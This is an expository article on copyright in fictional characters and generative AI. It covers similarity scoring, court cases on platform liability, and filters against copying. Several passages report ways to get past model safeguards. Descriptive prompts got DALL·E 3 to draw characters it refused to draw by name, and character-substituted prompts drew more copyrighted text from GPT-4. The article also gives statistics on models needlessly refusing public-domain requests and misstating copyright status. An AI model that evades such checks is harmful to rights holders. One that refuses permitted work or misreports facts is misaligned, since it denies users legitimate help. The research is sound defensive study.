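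Each evaluator works in two steps. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, first compares the passages on several narrow points and puts each comparison into one of five categories, from "clearly different" to "near-identical". It then reads its own findings, takes account of the weight given to each point, and chooses an overall verdict, which becomes a score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The character evaluator has six points:

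| Point | What the judge compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and traits | Personality, physical peculiarities, mannerisms, psychological complexity | High |
| Development | How the character changes, and why | High |
| Relationships | Patterns of interaction, balance of power, emotional tone | High |
| Background and motivation | Specific history and reasons for acting | Medium |
| Expression and behaviour | Habits and emotional reactions | Medium |
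| Role in the story | Hero, villain, mentor and so on | Very low |

Scharrenberg and Sun give only this order for character, but they give rough percentages for writing style, with vocabulary and sentence structure each counting for 20–25%. They chose all the weights by judgement, not from decided cases. The order is sensible, because Tull's role as the detective barely counts, while her tuning fork, her deafness and her odd friendship with her former husband fall under heavily weighted points.

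No evaluator separately scores a character's way of speaking. The narrative voice evaluator assesses the narrator, including whether the story is in the first person and how close it stays to the characters' thoughts, while the writing style evaluator assesses the whole passage. Holden Caulfield narrates his own novel, so these two evaluators would measure his voice fairly well. In a third-person novel, they would mix Tull's lines with the narration. A developer could fix this by extracting her dialogue and scoring it alone.

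PSALM is supposed to follow European law, but its weighted total creates a legal problem. Under the Court of Justice's furniture test, copying one recognisable creative element can be enough for infringement. A scene that took only Tull's method of questioning witnesses could meet that test and still get a low PSALM score, because it would do poorly on the other points. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that legal reasoning doesn't always add up factors in this way.

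### How accurate is PSALM?

To check the system, Scharrenberg and Sun prepared 50 pairs of passages, five for each evaluator, one for each possible score. The judge scored each pair five times. Of the 250 scores, 211 were within 0.1 of the intended score and 26 more were within 0.2. The average error was 0.028 for the best evaluators and 0.056 for the two worst, character and pastiche.

The character evaluator made its most serious mistakes on a pair of characters that Scharrenberg and Sun had designed to be "very similar," with an intended score of 0.8. Its five scores averaged 0.64, with three correct scores, one of 0.5 and one of 0.3. One of the judge's explanations for the low scores was that it had given too much weight to differences in wording and setting when the characters were nearly identical. This is a worrying mistake for a copyright test, because a renamed character in a new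 story will have different wording and a different setting. But five scores of one pair are too few to show how often it happens.

Scharrenberg and Sun wrote the passages to fit their own criteria, so a high score on this check shows only that GPT-5-nano applies those criteria consistently. No lawyer or literary expert rated the pairs, and the researchers say they are measuring stability, not legal validity.

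### Copied character or copied words?

Scharrenberg and Sun then used PSALM on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta. They took passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, whose works were out of copyright, and translated them into modern Dutch and English. They made about 500 training examples, each pairing a request for a scene in the style of the work with the real passage, and fine-tuned separate English and Dutch versions of the model on them.

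They also tested *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. They chose about 130 of the examples for removal and used a method called negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to treat the original passages as bad answers. A second part of the training tries to keep its other answers the same. These are the average scores for the passages chosen for removal:

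| | English, before fine-tuning | English, after fine-tuning | Both languages, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Style and narrative voice | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Content (character, plot, scenes, world) | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.31 |

Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that fine-tuning produced stylistic copying "extending beyond verbatim memorisation". Content similarity rose from 0.21 to 0.99, but shared wording rose to 1.00 at the same time. The fine-tuned model was reciting the passages in response to questions from its own training data. A recited passage has the same characters as the original, so the rise in content similarity is not strong evidence for their conclusion. Showing that a model had learned a character and not just the words would require outputs with a high character score and low word overlap.

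The results after unlearning come closer to that, because shared wording fell further than similarity in style and content. But the English model scored 0.18 for style and 0.21 for content before it saw any training examples, so little of the remaining similarity can be due to them. The Dutch model started at only 0.08 and 0.04, so its starting scores explain less of what remained. Shared wording stayed at more than twice its original level in both languages, so leftover phrases may account for part of the remaining similarity.

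The best evidence for Scharrenberg and Sun's claim is that, after unlearning, the judge still rated some individual outputs "very similar" or "near-identical" to the source, especially for character and world-building. These outputs would be examples of non-literal copying if they shared little wording with the source, but the paper doesn't report their word overlap.

Scharrenberg and Sun also used a statistical test to check whether unlearning returned the model to its original state, and concluded that it did not. However, their table compares the unlearned model with the fine-tuned one instead of the original, and the "baseline" score of 0.98 that the text gives for English plot similarity is actually the score after fine-tuning. The table also includes passages that the model was supposed to keep, where high scores are expected. In English, style and content scores on those passages stayed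 at about 0.83 to 0.86.

A better experiment would fine-tune a model on a novel, then ask it for new scenes with renamed characters. The researchers could discard any scene with high word overlap and compare the rest with scenes from a model not trained on the novel. If the fine-tuned model's scenes still had higher character scores, it would have copied more than the novel's wording.

### Recognising an unnamed character

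The most direct test is to replace the names of people and places in a generated scene, show it to a group of judges, and ask an open question such as "Does this remind you of an existing character?" Another group reads a *control*, a scene of the same length and genre about a generic character. The result is the difference between the two groups' recognition rates.

Character names strongly affect this kind of test. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, removed character names from existing role-playing tests and found that models did worse, because a famous name had let them draw on what they had learned about the character. An LLM judge that sees the name "Sherlock Holmes" at the top of a page may likewise rate the dialogue as typical of Holmes because of the name.

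Sherlock Holmes is a convenient example because almost everyone knows him. The numbers that follow are invented. A model writes a story about Ambrose Vane, who can tell from a visitor's sleeve that she is a typist, keeps his tobacco in a slipper, and plays the violin in the middle of the night. A retired army doctor narrates. The control story is about a private detective who notices a stopped clock and works out that the nephew committed the crime.

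| Invented results | Ambrose Vane | Stock detective |
|---|---|---|
| Names shared with the Holmes stories | 0 | 0 |
| Word overlap with the closest passage (ROUGE-L) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Judges who answer "Sherlock Holmes" | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Measured by names and shared wording, Vane is no more like Holmes than the stock detective is. But the judges can easily tell Vane and the stock detective apart. If the two stories were equally recognisable, a gap in recognition this wide would appear by chance in only about one in a thousand experiments.

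Without the control, the result of 17 out of 20 would be misleading, because Holmes is the first detective many people think of. Six of the 20 judges who read about a stopped clock named him. If about six judges in Vane's group would have said Holmes anyway, the details of the story persuaded about 11 of the other 14.

The researcher can then find out which details mattered by removing them one at a time and asking new judges. For example, recognition might fall to nine without the violin and the slipper but hardly change without the doctor. This takes many judges, and using an LLM instead would be much cheaper. But an LLM has probably been trained on all the Holmes stories and a good deal of writing about them, so it may recognise a character from a detail few people would notice. Researchers would have to check its answers against people's before relying on it.

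Recognition tests work badly for obscure characters such as Maureen Tull, because few judges will have read about them. The test would need judges who know the novels, or would have to show each judge a few pages from one novel alongside several generated scenes, and the choice of judges may decide the result.

### What the scores leave out

*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) describes a formal version of the filtering that courts do before they compare two works. The filtering comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, an American software case in which the court broke each program into its structural parts, removed the unprotected ones, and compared the rest. Most automatic scores omit this step. All 17 judges may have recognised Vane because he reads a stranger's life from her clothes, which fictional detectives have done for more than a century.

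Some measures filter out details that a test for copied expression should keep. *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, a competition in measuring story similarity, told entrants to look at abstract patterns of cause and progress and disregard concrete details such as names, objects and settings. This helps find a renamed plot, but the abstract pattern is the part most likely to be an unprotected idea, and much of the expression lies in the concrete details.

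PSALM has an evaluator for stock elements, but its average scores were about 0.5 to 0.67 both before fine-tuning, when the model's output had little in common with the Dutch novels, and afterwards, when the model was reciting them. PSALM also scores stock elements separately, rather than removing them and comparing the characters again, so a high character score might still come mostly from genre conventions.

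Phrase counting gives common phrases low ratios, which acts as a crude filter. Researchers could try something similar with traits and events. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) developed the Sui Generis score. It rates a plot element more highly the less often a language model would come up with the same element again when writing other stories. They found that stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 often shared plot elements. To adapt this for characters, a developer could generate a thousand detective stories and treat any trait that appears in many of them as stock. For example, a divorced detective who drinks would appear in many of the stories, while a tuning fork on a bootlace would appear in almost none.

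How often a trait appears in a model's stories depends on the model's training data. Models tend to put famous characters into other people's stories, so a lightning-shaped scar might appear in dozens out of a thousand stories about young wizards. The filter would then discard one of Rowling's most distinctive details as a stock element because the model had copied it so often. Counting traits in human-written books from before *Harry Potter* would avoid this, but would miss conventions that have developed since.

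No study has shown where to set the threshold. A PSALM score of 0.8 means a language model found two characters "very similar", and a result of 17 of 20 means most readers made the connection, but no court has said either would be enough for infringement. In the German case about the Pippi Longstocking costume, recognition alone was not enough.

Scharrenberg and Sun propose having legal experts label pairs of texts for likely infringement, which would at least show whether the scores match the experts' judgments. Researchers could also run the measures on works that courts have already ruled on, such as Colting's novel about Mr. C or the dining show with Del Boy. There are few such cases about characters in prose, though, and a language model trained on text about a case may reproduce the ruling. A threshold fitted to one country's cases might fail in another, and American courts disagree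 even among themselves about characters who exist only in prose.

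## Who is responsible for an infringing character

Suppose a fan sets up a Maureen Tull chatbot on a public platform. The fan writes a greeting and a short description, other users type questions, and a model writes Tull's answers. The platform may run its own model or rent one from another company. If the answers infringe, what Tull's author has to prove depends on who made the copy.

Whoever makes the copy is a *direct* infringer. Geddes (2024), in *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms*, explains that a direct infringer need only intend to make the copy, not to infringe. Lawyers call this intention *volition*, and someone who presses a photocopier's button by accident lacks it. A company that is responsible for another person's copying has *secondary* liability, which American judges divide into vicarious and contributory liability.

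| Claim against a company | Who made the copy | What else the owner must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The company | Nothing about knowledge or intent to infringe |
| Vicarious | Somebody else | The company could supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement |
| Contributory | Somebody else | The company intended people to use its service to infringe |

Secondary liability requires a direct infringer. According to Law360's *Judge Dismisses AI Infringement Claims In Music Lyric Suit* (2025), in March 2025 a California judge dismissed secondary liability claims over an AI company's output of song lyrics because the music companies had not shown that a third party infringed, though they could amend their complaint.

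The choice also affects fair use. If the user made the copy and the chat was fair use, there is no infringement for which the company could be liable.

### The Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox*

An early American case on secondary liability involved a film of *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem Company had a writer read the novel and describe parts of it, then filmed them without permission and sold the film to distributors. The courts treated showing the film as the infringement. Although other people had shown it, the Supreme Court held Kalem liable in 1911 because the company had advertised the film as a way to put the story on screen.

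Later cases were about technology that people could use lawfully or unlawfully. In 1984 the Court decided that Sony was not liable for selling the Betamax video recorder, since recording a programme to watch later was lawful. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, because there was evidence that the company wanted people to infringe. Grokster had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after a court order. It had also not tried to filter out infringing files, and it earned more from advertising when people used the software more.

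On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers sharing music illegally. Over two years, Cox cut off 32 customers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

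All nine justices sided with Cox. In an opinion for seven of them, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe. The copyright owner must prove that the company intended the infringement, by showing either that it actively encouraged people to infringe or that it sold a service with no substantial lawful use. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have left open other grounds for liability, including knowingly helping an infringer.

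In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the law professor Tyler Ochoa objects that Thomas treated a service like a product. He points out that Sony had no further dealings with people who bought its recorders, whereas a service provider has to decide whether to keep serving a customer it knows to be infringing. The objection is stronger for chatbots than for internet access, because Cox only carried its customers' files, while a chatbot company's model writes every reply.

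The *Cox* ruling soon affected a case about text. In August 2026, Judge Stein dismissed claims by the *New York Times* and other news publishers that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). The publishers had agreed to drop the claims after *Cox*, so Stein did not have to decide how far the ruling protects chatbot companies. He also refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory claims against Microsoft.

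### MiniMax and Midjourney

The main American cases on whether AI companies are responsible for copying characters involve pictures and video, not text. In 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. On May 22, 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case. He accepted that dozens of the studios' characters plausibly met the standard in *Towle*, and he let both the direct and secondary infringement claims proceed.

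The judge relied on sample images that the studios' own lawyers had generated. According to Loeb & Loeb, he found it plausible from these that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The studios also alleged that the images often included costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompts had not mentioned. This helps their claim of direct infringement, because it suggests that much of the protected expression came from the model rather than the user.

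Blumenfeld relied on MiniMax's advertising for the contributory claim. The company called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", used generated superheroes in its advertisements and paid Instagram users to promote it with the studios' characters. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, MiniMax also sponsored tutorials on making scenes such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. MiniMax will also find it hard to blame customers for the characters in its own advertisements.

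At this stage Blumenfeld had to assume the studios' allegations were true, so the studios still have to prove them. The samples show what Hailuo can do when a studio's lawyer tests it, but the studios will probably also need evidence of what customers made for the secondary claims.

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and a judge later joined their case with one by Warner Bros. The studios allege that Midjourney can draw their characters even when a user hasn't named them, and that it shows such pictures publicly to attract customers, according to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*. In July 2026, Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim because of *Cox*, arguing that the studios had alleged no active encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*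 (2026). The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading the ruling and that it still allows claims over intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Much of this dispute is about whether displaying a picture of a character invites customers to make their own. After *MiniMax*, the studios have a reasonable argument that it does, though they may have less evidence than they would against a company that paid for tutorials.

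Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by mid-October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The direct claim would continue even if Midjourney won the motion. On September 29 a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model.

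A copyright owner suing over text would have a harder case than the studios, because a new line of Hermione's dialogue has no single original to match. The reasoning about advertising applies more easily, because a company that advertises a chat with Hermione is encouraging people to use the character, whatever the medium.

### Song lyrics in Munich

A German court has already ruled against the company running a model in a case about text. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT could reproduce large parts of nine German song lyrics. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

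The judges found copying in both the model and its output. They considered the model's weights to contain a reproduction of the lyrics because the model had memorised them. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI could not rely on Germany's exception for text and data mining, because the lyrics were not stored for further mining. Days earlier, however, an English judge had held that the model behind the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used in training.

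OpenAI argued that users were responsible for whatever they prompted ChatGPT to write. The Munich judges disagreed because the prompts were simple. OpenAI had chosen the training texts, built the models and run them, so it had much more influence on the words than a user who only asked for a song. They ordered OpenAI to stop, even though removing lyrics from a trained model is difficult.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law and consulting firm MME (2026). *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an online case tracker, still listed the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court in July 2026.

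The judgment's finding about the model's weights may not extend to characters, which a model can learn without memorising any one passage. Its reasoning about prompts applies more directly, because "answer as Pippi Longstocking" is as simple a prompt as a request for a song. A user who wrote several pages about how Pippi should speak would contribute much more to the result.

### Should platforms answer for their chatbots?

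Disney's letter to Character.AI partly prompted Herrera's (2026) Fordham law journal article, *Infringement Through Imitation*. Herrera concludes that chatbots playing copyrighted characters most likely infringe. She argues that the platforms should be liable instead of the users, because the platforms generate, distribute and control the characters.

Her conclusion about infringement is probably right for Hermione Granger or Darth Vader, but less certain for Tull, who exists only in prose.

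Her conclusion about responsibility is harder for platforms to answer, but they can argue that users do the copying. The fan chooses Tull and writes her description, and other users direct the conversation. In 2008 the Second Circuit accepted a similar argument about a cable company's remote video recorder, holding that the customers who pressed "record" made the copies even though the programmes were stored on the company's computers.

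A customer who records a film chooses exactly what the machine will copy, but a user who types Tull's name supplies only the name, which copyright doesn't protect. Tull's habits and her way of catching liars come from the model. Most creators on Character.AI write little about their characters, so the company's model probably supplies most of what those characters say. Geddes similarly argues that a user who asks an image generator for a male superhero and gets Captain America may not be liable, because the picture depends heavily on what the model already contains.

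Platforms can also point to the *safe harbor* for hosting in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects companies that store material for users. A company can qualify without monitoring everything on its service, but it must remove infringing material promptly after learning about it, have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

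This protection should cover the fan's greeting and description, since the fan wrote them and the platform stores them. It fits Tull's replies much less well, because no user posted them. A platform that followed the removal rules could therefore still face a claim about what its own model wrote.

A platform's last reply is that it never intended anyone to infringe. *Cox* makes this a strong defence to a contributory claim. Character.AI has plenty of lawful uses, since many of its characters are original or otherwise unconnected with a fandom. But intent is irrelevant to direct infringement, so the defence helps only if the platform first persuades the judge that the users made the copies.

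### Which facts increase the risk?

Control matters most in a direct claim. A company that writes Tull's persona prompt, fine-tunes a model on her dialogue and runs the chatbot does nearly everything that produces her lines. A company that only rents a general model to the platform has a better argument that somebody else made the copy. Anderson, in a New York University law journal article about the rules before *Cox*, warned that the law could penalise developers for staying in contact with their users, although that contact lets them improve a system after release.

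A company that rents out a general model may still be liable for a specific tool it supplies with the model. In May 2026, a California judge let authors continue a contributory infringement claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026). NVIDIA's software for building language models had many lawful uses, but the claim was about scripts in it that allegedly existed to download a dataset containing pirated books. An author could try the same argument against a company that offers a ready-made Tull persona, which has few uses except to imitate Tull.

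A company that can control infringement and profits from it may face a vicarious claim even if it knew nothing about the infringement. *Cox* did not change this kind of liability, and a lower court had already cleared Cox of it because customers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. A role-play service with a flat fee could make the same argument, but the author could answer that people subscribe to talk to famous characters. An internet provider's customers have many reasons to pay besides infringement.

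Since *Cox*, promotion has been the strongest evidence for a contributory claim. An advertisement for "your favourite detective, Maureen Tull" would be much worse for a platform than a fan's chatbot that its staff had never noticed. Putting Tull on the front page would probably also be much worse, if an employee chose her.

Knowledge alone is no longer enough for contributory liability, and judges are still working out what happens when a company ignores specific complaints. The photographer Michael Grecco said he had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures and it did nothing. Days after *Cox*, a California judge let his claims proceed, observing that Cox had at least tried to discourage its customers. The decision fits poorly with Thomas's opinion, which seems to require active encouragement. In a direct claim, knowledge can make the infringement wilful, which raises the maximum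 statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 for each work.

Before suing, Tull's author therefore has good reason to write to the platform with links to the chatbot and examples from the novels. If the company leaves the chatbot up, it risks losing its protection as a host, and the author can use the letter to argue that any later copying was wilful.

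## Filters on prompts and outputs

In late November 2024, users of Character.AI found that most of its Harry Potter chatbots had disappeared, along with characters from *Game of Thrones*, the DC comics and *Looney Tunes*. A Severus Snape chatbot had taken part in 47.3 million chats, according to Dupré's report for the news site Futurism, *Users Furious as Character.AI Deletes Countless Beloved “Harry Potter” Chatbots*. Some users blamed Warner Bros. Discovery because it held film rights to all of these characters.

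Dupré's *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They're Not Coming Back* reports the company's explanation that it had removed a group of characters for violating copyright law or its own policies and would add them to its blocklists. The company did not say whether a copyright owner had asked for the removal. Copyright may not have been the only reason. A month earlier, the family of a 14-year-old Florida boy had sued the company over his suicide, which followed an intense attachment to a chatbot of the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen, and characters from that series were among the most affected by the deletions.

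The pattern of removals suggests that a program was matching titles. Most chatbots called "Ronald Weasley" disappeared, while most called "Ron Weasley" stayed. "Sirius Black" disappeared, but "Sirius Orion Black", "Husband Snape" and "Dad Snape" stayed. Some users referred to Harry as "the boy who lived". TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* found chatbots named "Harold Putter" and "Dany Dragonlady".

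In late September 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters, including those from Pixar, *Star Wars* and Marvel films. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Disney alleged copyright and trademark infringement and was also worried about its reputation. It cited a report by two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, which had found Character.AI chatbots engaging in grooming and sexual exploitation in chats with accounts registered to children. A Character.AI spokesperson replied that users had created the characters, that the company had removed them, and that owners should decide how people interact with their property. The company also hoped that owners would bring their characters to the platform and earn money from them.

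In February 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance also promised to stop its Seedance 2.0 video model from generating famous characters after Disney and Paramount Skydance sent letters of complaint, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026).

Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, left in September 2026 to become Disney's chief technology officer, as the company announced in *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for certain claims Character.AI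 holds and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. The licence does not allow Character.AI's users to recreate Disney characters such as Darth Vader. A bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, 2026. Existing adult users will keep their chat histories and characters, including any that the blocklists missed.

### Blocked names

A blocklist checks chatbot titles or user messages for listed names and rejects any title or message that contains one. It takes little compute, and it stops people who just type "Harry Potter".

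Names matter more in trademark law than in copyright. A name filter would reject a story about a librarian who happens to be called Harry Potter, but accept one about a character called Harold Putter who has Potter's scar, murdered parents and red-haired friend.

A developer can add nicknames and likely misspellings to the list, but each addition blocks more unrelated text. A filter that rejected "the boy who lived" would also reject a news story that used the phrase for a child rescued from a flood.

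### Rewritten prompts

A program can reword a request before it reaches the model instead of rejecting it. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 did this. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) simulated the process by giving GPT-4 the instructions that DALL·E used. GPT-4 turned the prompt "Mario" into a description of a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. The new prompt left out the name but described the combination of details that copyright may protect.

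The study tested 50 popular characters from films, cartoons and games, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. GPT-4V, a model that can read images, judged whether each picture was recognisable as the character, with an accuracy of 82.5%. The open model Playground v2.5 drew about 60% of the characters when given only their names, and about 48% when given descriptions of about 60 words that left the names out. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Mario.

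To automatically find words that could make a model draw a character without using its name, the researchers counted which words appeared most often with that name in LAION, a huge collection of image captions. Five of these keywords worked almost as well as a 60-word description, and 20 worked better. DALL·E 3 refused to draw some characters by name, but certain descriptions got past its safeguards.

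The researchers also tried *negative prompts*, which list things that a picture should not contain. At each step of drawing, the generator steers away from what the negative prompt would produce. The table shows how many of the 50 characters GPT-4V recognised in Playground's pictures, averaged over three runs:

| Negative prompt | User typed the name | Program rewrote the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
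| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting the prompt alone halved the number of characters copied. It tended to fail when the new prompt still contained words closely associated with the character. Combining rewriting with the most detailed negative prompt left about four characters out of 50, and the pictures still showed the general kind of thing the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey. The combination also worked on three other image models, but a video model still produced about 11 characters, down from 28.

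These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence about today's image generators, but parts of them should apply to text. Descriptions can also prompt a language model to produce a famous character, though the best keywords would probably come from ordinary web pages rather than captions.

The general negative prompt "Copyrighted character" did nothing, while one that named the character and its features helped a great deal. But a program can name the character only if it knows which one the user has in mind. The researchers assumed that it did. Identifying the character is easy for a request that includes "Mario" and much harder for a request about a detective with a tuning fork.

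Chat models have no standard equivalent of a negative prompt. The closest is probably the method Alshehyari and colleagues tested, which steers a model away from the words that a small model trained on the novels is likely to produce.

Rewriting prompts could even backfire when the model generates text. If a program replaces "Maureen Tull" with a full description of her, the model may write Tull's habits and voice under another name. The result would pass a name filter, and the new name could weaken a defence of pastiche.

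### Instructions and refusals

A developer can instead use the system prompt to tell the model not to copy. The model processes this instruction along with the whole conversation, so it could in principle apply it to plot, personality or voice. But the general instruction in the CopyBench test hardly reduced the number of stories with copied characters. An instruction that named Tull's habits might work better, as the specific negative prompts did, though it would also add those habits to the text the model predicts from. On a role-play service, the instruction would conflict with a persona prompt telling the model to stay in character.

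*Refusal training* puts the rule into the model's weights. During fine-tuning, the developer includes requests the model should turn down, each paired with a polite refusal. What the model learns to refuse depends on the developer's rules, which OpenAI publishes in its Model Spec. The 2024 version required the assistant to respect creators and their intellectual property, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Its two examples, song lyrics and a paywalled article, both involve the risk of repeating someone's wording, so they give little guidance on a new scene for Hermione, fan fiction or a parody.

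A later version made respect for creators a platform-level rule, the Spec's highest level of authority, above developers' and users' instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, which reorganised the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new and old versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

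Models can refuse too few requests or too many. Mueller, Görge and colleagues, in *LLMs and Memorization*, used 1,147 prompts to ask seven chat models available in January 2024 for long passages from 20 copyrighted books and 20 in the public domain. GPT-4 reproduced an average of about 33,000 characters per public-domain book and only 775 per copyrighted book, so it clearly treated the two groups differently. But it also refused 18–19% of the requests about public-domain books. In some answers it gave the correct publication date of an old book and then claimed that the book was still in copyright.

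GPT-3.5 was stricter. Only about 1% of its answers contained a long copyrighted passage, but it needlessly refused 35% to 91% of requests for public-domain text. The range probably depends on whether one counts refusals that gave no copyright reason. The strongest method that Alshehyari and colleagues tested also blocked some harmless factual questions about the novels.

Whether a refusal is needless depends on the country's copyright law. Mueller and colleagues used the European rule, under which copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Refusing to recite George Orwell's *1984* would be unnecessary in Germany, where the book has been out of copyright since 2021, but sensible in the United States, where it remains in copyright until the end of 2044.

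Refusal training mostly responds to how a request looks, so it works when someone asks for the first chapter of a Harry Potter book. A request for a story about a boy wizard looks harmless because Harry appears only in the model's answer.

### Checks on finished text

An output filter checks the model's text, so it can catch a character the user didn't ask for. Character.AI's guidelines, in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, describe a mix of automated moderation, human review and limits built into the models.

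The simplest output filter looks for matching wording. Mueller and colleagues counted only matches longer than 160 characters. They borrowed this threshold by analogy from a German law on websites that host users' uploads, which presumes, under certain conditions, that shorter extracts fall under an exception such as quotation or pastiche. They also allowed for single changed words, such as British spellings in an American edition, and found 52.5% more matches than with an exact search.

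A filter like this detects verbatim copying well, but a user can evade it. One test prompt asked for the opening of a book with every "a" changed to 4 and every "o" to 0, and GPT-4 reproduced more text in response to prompts of this type than to direct requests. A filter that matches wording also misses a character described in new words, as MemFree did when Chen and colleagues tested it.

Mueller and colleagues counted summaries as safe because copyright does not protect ideas. That looks too lenient for fiction now that Judge Stein has ruled that a jury could find a summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel.

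To catch Nora Quill, the renamed Maureen Tull, the filter needs an LLM judge that scores personality, habits and speech. This is slower because another model has to read every reply. The filter may also act too late, because chatbots usually display a reply as they write it. An older version of GPT-4 sometimes began a copyrighted passage and stopped after a few words, presumably because a filter had cut it off. Cutting off a reply works for a famous first line, but a character may become recognisable only after several paragraphs or replies, and by then the user has read them.

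### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a general chatbot writes a million replies and 5,000 of them copy a protected character. A filter catches 95% of the copies and wrongly flags 2% of the other replies. These numbers are invented, but those rates would be good for a filter of this kind.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a character | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Does not | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |

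The filter flags 24,650 replies, and only 4,750 of those flags are right, or about one in five. The reason is that innocent replies outnumber copies by 199 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces more flags than the copies do. If *p* is the share of replies that copy, *r* the share of copies the filter catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*pr* / (*pr* + *f*(1 − *p*))

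Catching more copies would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the filter caught every copy (*r* = 100%), only about 20% of its flags would be correct. To get that share to half, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to just under 0.5%.

If the same filter ran on a service built for role-play, and a quarter of the million replies copied protected characters, it would flag 237,500 replies correctly and 15,000 wrongly, so 94% of its flags would be right. Therefore, a filter's accuracy on a benchmark, where perhaps half the examples are copies, doesn't predict how it will do on ordinary traffic.

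GPT-4V's accuracy of 82.5% was good enough for comparing remedies on 50 characters. But if a company had used it to screen the million outputs, and it had the same error rate on pictures that weren't copies, it would have caught 4,125 copies and raised about 174,000 false alarms.

A real filter also has to compare each reply with many characters. If it checks a list of 1,000, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, it will flag nearly 10% of replies that copy no character, assuming the errors are independent.

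One remedy is to send flagged replies to a slower, more careful check. If that check kept 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, 4,275 copies and 995 innocent replies would remain, and about 81% of the flags would be right. The second check would also miss another 475 copies. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, but two language models may well make the same ones, such as treating every violin-playing detective as Sherlock Holmes.

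### A list of traits

The law suggests a better filter than a list of names. For each character, a developer could list the traits that make up the protected combination, and record where each one first appeared and when copyright in that work ends. The dates have to belong to the traits because, as Posner held in *Klinger*, the early version of a character can be free while later additions are not. Here are three sample entries:

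| Trait | First appearance | United States | Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hercule Poirot's egg-shaped head, moustache and "little grey cells" | *The Mysterious Affair at Styles* (1920) | Free | Protected until the end of 2046 |
| Poirot's wheelchair and false moustache | *Curtain* (1975) | Protected until the end of 2070 | Protected until the end of 2046 |
| Winston Smith's diary and his affair with Julia | *1984* (1949) | Protected until the end of 2044 | Free |

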